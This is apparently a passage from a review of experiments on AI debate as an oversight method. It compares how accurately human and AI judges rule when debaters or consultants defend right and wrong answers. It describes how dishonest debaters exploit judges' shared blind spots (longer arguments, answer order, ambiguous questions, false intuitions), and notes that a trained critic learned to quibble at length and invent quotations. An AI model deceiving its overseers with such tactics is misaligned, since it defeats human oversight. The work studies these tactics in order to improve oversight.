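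After debates, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The rise after debates shows that people can give up a wrong belief, but judges who start below 50% would also improve if they switched to guessing. With roughly a hundred people in each of the five human experiments, 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a benefit that carries over, but by their own test the difference is compatible with chance.

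AI judges knew far more than people at the start, so they had less to gain from the debates, and the two groups' results are hard to compare directly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Mistakes that judges share

Repeating a judgment shows whether the judge's mistakes are random. Khan and colleagues had an AI judge vote several times on the same debate and took the majority answer. Three votes raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and removed 19% of its mistakes, so its accuracy must have risen from roughly 79% to 83%. More votes didn't help. If the mistakes had been independent, three votes would have raised accuracy to 89%, and 25 votes to over 99%. Most of the mistakes were therefore ones the judge made every time it judged the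 same debate, and a dishonest debater could learn to look for such debates.

Khan and colleagues found several such weaknesses in AI judges, which preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, favoured answers because of their position on the page, and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. The researchers limited the first two weaknesses by capping the length of arguments and showing each debate with the answers in both orders. Training would reward debaters for finding weaknesses that nobody has thought to limit.

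Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge reasoned incorrectly in eleven of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw, but the judge did not recognize it. The other twelve were about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in the way that suited its answer.

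People's mistakes were more varied. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Of the roughly two dozen debates the judges got wrong, a third ended too early, either after a single round or just after the judge had changed her mind. In 46%, the honest debater left out evidence that would have helped. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held, a kind of mistake that other judges are likely to share.

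Combining several judges should therefore help people more than it helps AI models, and in the 2026 experiment it did. A weighted vote raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy, even as the panels grew from three to seven. Discussion could lower accuracy. When all the members of a panel were similar, a minority with the right answer changed its answer more often than a minority with the wrong one, even though the members who were right had been more confident. In mixed panels, minorities with the wrong answer changed it more often.

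A judge's confidence only partly indicates which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people were at least 75% sure of, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of those verdicts were right. But in the earlier experiment, human judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. The AI judges were overconfident throughout.

### Stronger debaters

If honesty wins at equilibrium, judges should become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Khan and colleagues tested this in a tournament of twenty debaters, which they made from four language models by varying how many arguments each model wrote and whether it revised them. They rated each debater by how often it persuaded the judge, on the Elo scale used in chess. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters.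 They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was more accurate when the debater's rating was higher.

More persuasive consultants, by contrast, made judges less accurate. The experiment with human debaters fits both trends. Replacing GPT-4 with people raised judges' accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. One reason for the drop in consultancy was that GPT-4 lied badly. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one, whereas human consultants who lied fooled the judge 40% of the time.

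The trend is much weaker outside the story task. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy rose somewhat with the debaters' ratings when the judge couldn't see the article, and hardly at all when the judge could. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made a debater more likely to win but didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy. They took this as a mildly bad sign for training, because such selection is a simple approximation of training to win.

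Both studies improved the two sides equally and kept the judge the same. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which measured how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one in four games, including debate. At a given gap in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in every game as the gap widened. Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but their own answers are harder to criticise. It isn't obvious which effect will dominate as both grow.

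Training on human ratings had already taught the models in these experiments to be honest before anyone asked them to lie, and some conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues raise the same worry about people. They saw no way, except by training debaters much harder, to rule out a dishonest strategy that works at the Nash equilibrium but that none of their student debaters had found. The upward trend therefore covers the range from poor liars to fairly good ones. In Google DeepMind's later training run, the critic did find a dishonest strategy that worked, which was to quibble at length.

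Only the digit game reached near-optimal play, because the programs could search the game and consult the judge. The honest side won about nine times in ten, whereas the judge was right six times in ten without the debate. The lies that still won did so because of a fixed gap in the rules, so better play by the honest side would probably not have stopped them.

### Longer debates

In theory, every extra statement lets a debate settle harder questions, but experiments with untrained debaters have rarely found any benefit from extra statements. This negative result has held up better than any other since 2022.

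| Study | What the researchers varied | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | One turn or two | No significant help from either |
| Khan and colleagues | One to six rounds | Best after one or two rounds for AI judges; weaker judges then got worse |
| Kenton and colleagues | One round or three | No significant difference |
| Elasky and colleagues | With or without rebuttals | No measurable difference |

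Letting people question the debaters between rounds didn't help either. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate to whatever she is least sure about.

The digit game is a partial exception, since going from four pixels to six raised the honest program's share of wins from 85.2% to 88.9%. But the judge was also more accurate with six random pixels than with four, and debate improved its accuracy by less, 29.5 percentage points with six pixels compared with 37 with four.

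One possible reason is that the questions were too easy to need a long debate. Kenton and colleagues suspected this of the story task, where one quotation from the right passage can settle a question and leave nothing to refute. In the code and puzzle experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first verdict. A second possible reason is that untrained debaters don't know how to use later turns. Replies did help in the DeepMind run, where the critic had learned to invent quotations, so rebuttals may help only when a debater lies skillfully.

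Michael and colleagues let human judges choose when to end a debate. A quarter of the debates that the judges got wrong ended after one round, so another round might have prevented some of those mistakes. The researchers suggested making judges wait for at least one more round after the first, or after changing their minds. They didn't test this, and judges who stop early may also be careless in other ways.

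Irving and colleagues wanted the judge's opinion to have stopped changing by the last statement. The flat results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because average accuracy can stay the same while verdicts on individual questions change. Even if the verdicts had settled, some of them were wrong. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge was wrong on about one question in four after three rounds, and more rounds didn't make it more accurate.
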